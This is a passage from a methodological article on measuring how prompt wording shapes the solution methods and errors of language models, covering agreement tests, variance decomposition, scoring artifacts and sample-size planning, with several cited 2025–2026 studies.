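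If both models receive the algebraic wording, they both use algebra with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and both use the other route with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so they use the same route 74% of the time. Under the verbal wording, they use the same route 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 62% of the time. If an experimenter picks one of the two wordings at random and gives it to both models, they use the same route 68% of the time.

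Suppose the experimenter draws a wording separately for each model. Model 1 uses algebra 60% of the time overall and Model 2 uses it 50% of the time. The draws are independent, so the models use the same method with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. Giving both models the same wording therefore raises their agreement by 18 percentage points.

The same calculation works for any number of routes and wordings. Let p₁(r|w) be the chance that Model 1 takes route r under wording w, and let p̄₁(r) be its average over the wordings, with p₂ and p̄₂ defined in the same way for Model 2. Then:

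agreement on the same wording = average over w of Σ p₁(r|w) × p₂(r|w)

agreement on separate wordings = Σ p̄₁(r) × p̄₂(r)

difference = Σ Cov[p₁(r|w), p₂(r|w)]

Each sum runs over the routes. The covariance in the last line is the average, across wordings, of the product of the two models' rates of using a route, minus the product of their average rates. It is positive when the wordings that make one model use a route more also make the other use it more. In the example, each model's use of algebra is 0.3 above its average under one wording and 0.3 below it under the other, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The second route adds another 0.09, for a total of 0.18. For Models 1 and 3, the difference is only 9 points (66% against 57%), because the wording changes Model 3's use of each route half as much.

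With only two wordings, separate draws still give both models the same wording half the time. If the experimenter requires the wordings to differ, agreement falls to 32% and the difference doubles to 36 points. With W wordings, this requirement multiplies the difference by W/(W − 1), so a report should state whether the wordings were drawn separately or required to differ.

The test is more practical than the logit because a judge only has to decide whether two solutions to the same problem use the same method, so the categories don't need to apply across problems. The experimenter must still calculate the difference within each problem and then average the results, because pooling the problems would mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the mathematics.

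Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades. Builders of safety-critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program, in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, built on the earlier result that separately developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They showed that diverse development methods make simultaneous failure less likely. In theory, the versions can even fail together less often than independent ones, which happens when the covariance between their failures is negative, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains. The route test could also give a negative number if a wording pushed one model towards algebra and another away from it.

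Programs written by language models also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 programs, which differed in the model, the agent software or the programming language, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. The shared failures could come from difficult inputs, shared training or the way the task was described, and the comparison does not separate these causes. Sampling a new wording for each model changes only the last of them.

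An experimenter can run the same test on mistakes by replacing "same route" with "same wrong answer". That version is more directly relevant to how much weight to give two evaluators' agreement, because they can take the same route without making the same mistake. It needs many more runs if the models are rarely wrong.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Several recent studies divide the variation in models' results in this way, though none measures which solution method the models use. Most draw on generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that separates differences between students from differences between examiners, questions and occasions.

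The study closest to the crossed design is *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, by Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026). They gave 12 models 10 different prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 runs of each. A program counted the ideas and rated their originality.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
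| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The prompt's share was about nine times as large for originality as for the number of ideas, even though both were measured on the same responses. Wording that has little effect on accuracy may therefore still have a larger effect on the route a model takes. The 36% isn't a typical figure for paraphrases, because only four of the prompts were minor variations, such as new phrasing or spelling errors, and some changed the instructions, for example by giving the model a creative persona. There was also only one task, so the results don't show how the shares would vary from problem to problem.

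Averaging across models can hide the effect of a wording when individual models respond to it differently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of 141 chatbot responses under differently worded instructions. The average effect of wording across the judges contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the overall rating, while the interaction between wording and judge (how much the effect of wording differed from one judge to another) contributed 12.4%.

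In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave a larger panel of 29 models short logic problems about words such as "probably" and "might", and varied the question while keeping the logic fixed. For example, they compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with "not". The prefix helped 25 models and slightly hurt the other four.

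Accuracy moved in the same direction for 25 of 29 models, which suggests a clear wording effect, but the size of the change varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 61 points when the question used "not", while eleven models moved by less than 5 points in either direction. A sum-of-squares calculation on the published accuracies attributes about 48% of the variation to the model, 24% to the wording and 28% to their interaction.

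The two wordings may not be quite equivalent, though. "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, as Hasan and colleagues point out, and Sonnet's share of "Yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%. They also ran each prompt only once and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the size of the effect may differ in models that reason before answering.

The same study shows that a question can hide models' preferences if it strongly pushes nearly all of them towards the same answer. Most of the models had a bias towards "Yes" or "No" that persisted across different kinds of inference. Yet 28 of the 29 leaned towards "Yes" when asked whether "probably" implies "might", while 13 leaned towards "Yes" and 16 towards "No" when asked whether two probable events are probably both true. A comparison of models' preferences for solution methods should likewise include problems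 on which the models don't all use the same method.

### When the scoring creates the effect

The largest estimates of sensitivity to wording are partly due to how researchers mark the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. It compared traditional automatic scoring, which relied on the probabilities of the answer options or on rigid matching, with a language model that judged whether the answer was right. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates under the traditional scoring and 0.5 points under the judge. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

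Messing found the same problem in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the terms involving the prompt contributed 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average. A fifth variant omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Counting these cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Jawandhia and colleagues had to review 15% to 20% of their 5,214 geometry answers by hand, because their program couldn't match equivalent forms such as 4√3 and √48.

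However, better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity. On the competition problems in MATH, traditional scoring already included a careful check for equivalent expressions, and rankings were equally stable under both methods. But when people checked a sample of 50 of these problems, only 68% had answers that were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates. Stable average accuracy can therefore hide many changes on individual problems. These templates reworded the instructions but not the problems.

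*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of the variation in most open models' answers to prompt changes such as typos, extra punctuation and paraphrases, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with Messing's much lower 2.7%, which concerns the average over many questions instead of single answers. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once and describe their figures as upper bounds. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording, this method would attribute nearly all of the variation to the prompts.

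Paraphrases lowered accuracy less than typos did. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and GPT-5's by 5.7 points with minimal reasoning.

Labelling errors that depend on the wording distort the results of an experiment on routes in a similar way. They can add to the wording term in the formula and to the covariance in the agreement test.

### Why each version needs several runs

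Random variation between runs mostly inflates the model-specific effect. In the invented example, the true sum of squares for that effect is 0.030. If the experimenter estimates the six probabilities from ten runs each, chance adds about 0.028 on average, which nearly doubles it. With one run each, chance adds about 0.28, nine times the true value.

An experimenter with several runs per cell can estimate this noise and subtract it, but one with a single run per cell can't separate it from the interaction. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares the scores that seven companies' models gave to the same texts, illustrates the difficulty. It divides the variation in scores among texts, models and a residual, and treats the residual as variation specific to each pairing of model and text.

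The model must also generate a new reply for each repeated run. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language models to score responses three times each and found that 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies, because the service that passed on the requests had stored the earlier replies. Someone who missed the copying would conclude that the models were perfectly consistent and attribute all the remaining noise to interactions. Anand noticed it because each reply carried an identifier, which an experimenter can easily record.

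The agreement test is less demanding here. Two models' runs are independent of each other, so chance makes the estimated agreement less precise but doesn't bias it.

### How many problems and paraphrases

An experimenter who collects a thousand solutions to only ten problems learns little about other problems. The error margins should therefore be calculated with a bootstrap that resamples whole problems. The experimenter draws problems at random with replacement until the sample has as many problems as the original set, keeps all the solutions to each one, and recalculates the result. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the result depends on which problems were in the set.

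Giving all the models the same problems also makes comparisons between them more precise, because differences in difficulty largely cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. If two models each solve about half the tasks, the difference between their scores must be about 11 percentage points to be significant when the analysis compares only overall scores. Comparing the models task by task reduces this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

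For a difference in route preference between two models under one framing, the uncertainty is roughly:

variance = A/P + B/(P × K) + C/(P × K × R)

Here P is the number of problems, K is the number of paraphrases of each problem, and R is the number of runs of each paraphrase. A measures how much the gap between the models varies across problems, B how much it varies across paraphrases of the same problem, and C how much it varies across runs. The next table shows different ways to divide 480 runs per model, using the invented values A = 0.04, B = 0.04 and C = 0.32.

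| Problems | Paraphrases of each | Runs of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 120 | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 120 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, an experimenter needs a standard error of at most about 3.6 points. With these values, 120 problems with two paraphrases in each framing and two runs of each would be enough. For three models and two framings, that would require 2,880 solutions. The design in the last row is slightly more precise, but with single runs the experimenter can't separate noise from the model-specific effect.

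Detecting a model-specific wording effect of the same size may take about twice as many problems, because the experimenter has to subtract one uncertain gap from another. The values of A, B and C will differ between experiments. Messing recommends estimating such quantities in a small pilot study before deciding how to allocate the remaining runs.

Adding problems doesn't reduce every kind of error. Anand studied benchmarks in which a language model scores other models' responses. If the judge tends to favour one model's style, it does so on every question, so adding questions doesn't reduce that error. On one benchmark, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. With one judge, no number of questions would have been enough to reach a slightly higher standard of reliability.

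The same thing can happen with paraphrases. If one person writes all the algebraic statements in a terse style, and that style makes Model 1 use algebra more than Model 2, adding more problems won't remove the difference. The remedy is to have several people write each framing, each for many problems.

### What rewording cannot settle

No wording is neutral, so a model's preference is always relative to the wordings in the experiment. In the invented example, Model 3 uses algebra 25 points more than Model 1 when the two wordings are weighted equally. The gap would be 10 points with only the algebraic wording, 40 with only the verbal wording, and 32.5 if three quarters of the statements were verbal. Each figure is correct for its mix of wordings. The gap between Models 1 and 2 is 10 points in every case, because changing the wording shifts both models' use of algebra by the same amount.

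Some researchers treat their prompts as a sample from a larger population, which would allow conclusions beyond the prompts they used. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three types of prompt as a sample of commonly used strategies. But nobody has a list of all possible wordings to draw from at random, and three is a very small sample. It is safer to name the wordings used and check whether the preference holds in each framing separately.

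The models are not a random sample either. Researchers usually choose them deliberately, so Messing treats them as fixed. The results then apply to those models, and a new one could respond differently.

If a wording affects all the models in the same way, that doesn't prove it would affect every solver that way. Suppose every model chooses the chair first when it reads about a committee. The word "committee" may make that argument easier to see, or all the models may have learned from textbooks that use this argument for committees. Both explanations predict the same wording term and the same covariance. Testing people, or a model with very different training data, could help distinguish them.

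The hardest case is when every model uses the same method under every wording. The wording, model and interaction terms are then zero, and the problem term alone accounts for the choice of method. In the agreement test, the models use the same method 100% of the time whether or not they receive the same wording. The experimenter can conclude that these wordings didn't cause the agreement, but can't tell whether the method is the only sensible one for the problem or the models all overlook the same alternatives.

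Telling the models to use another route would help distinguish between these explanations. More paraphrases wouldn't, because both explanations predict the same result for every new wording. If the models easily solve the problem by the other route, the mathematics didn't force their original choice. If they all fail, the route may be unworkable or the models may share a weakness. A correct solution by a person using that route would show that the models share a weakness.
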